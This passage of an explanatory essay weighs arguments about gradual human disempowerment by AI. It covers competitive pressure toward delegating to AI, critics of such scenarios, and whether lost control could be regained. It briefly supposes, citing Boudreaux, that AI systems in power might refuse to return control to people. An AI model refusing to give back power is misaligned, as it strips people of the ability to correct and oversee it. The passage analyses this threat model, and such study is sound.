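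People might at first remain rich while losing influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities. AI's demand for resources could harm people even if no system had decided to expand.

Estep acknowledges the parallel, but says that Kulveit and colleagues did not connect the process with instrumental convergence. The deeper disagreement is over how much people's willingness to delegate should reassure us. Estep expects humanized AI to share human values, and expects people to give it more influence because it decides well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend is not enough, because competition would still displace people. A company that insisted on strict human oversight could lose business to one that did not, so each manager might have a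 good reason to delegate even if nobody wanted the overall result.

Not everyone accepts that the result would be bad, or that it is likely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Nyholm (2022) challenged the assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. Estep's thesis also relies on continued progress, which a shortage of computing power or electricity could halt.

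People could also hand over a great deal of control and later take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control does not count as permanent disempowerment if people still have a realistic way to recover. Boudreaux gives three reasons they might not: the AI systems in charge might refuse to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions could be very costly.
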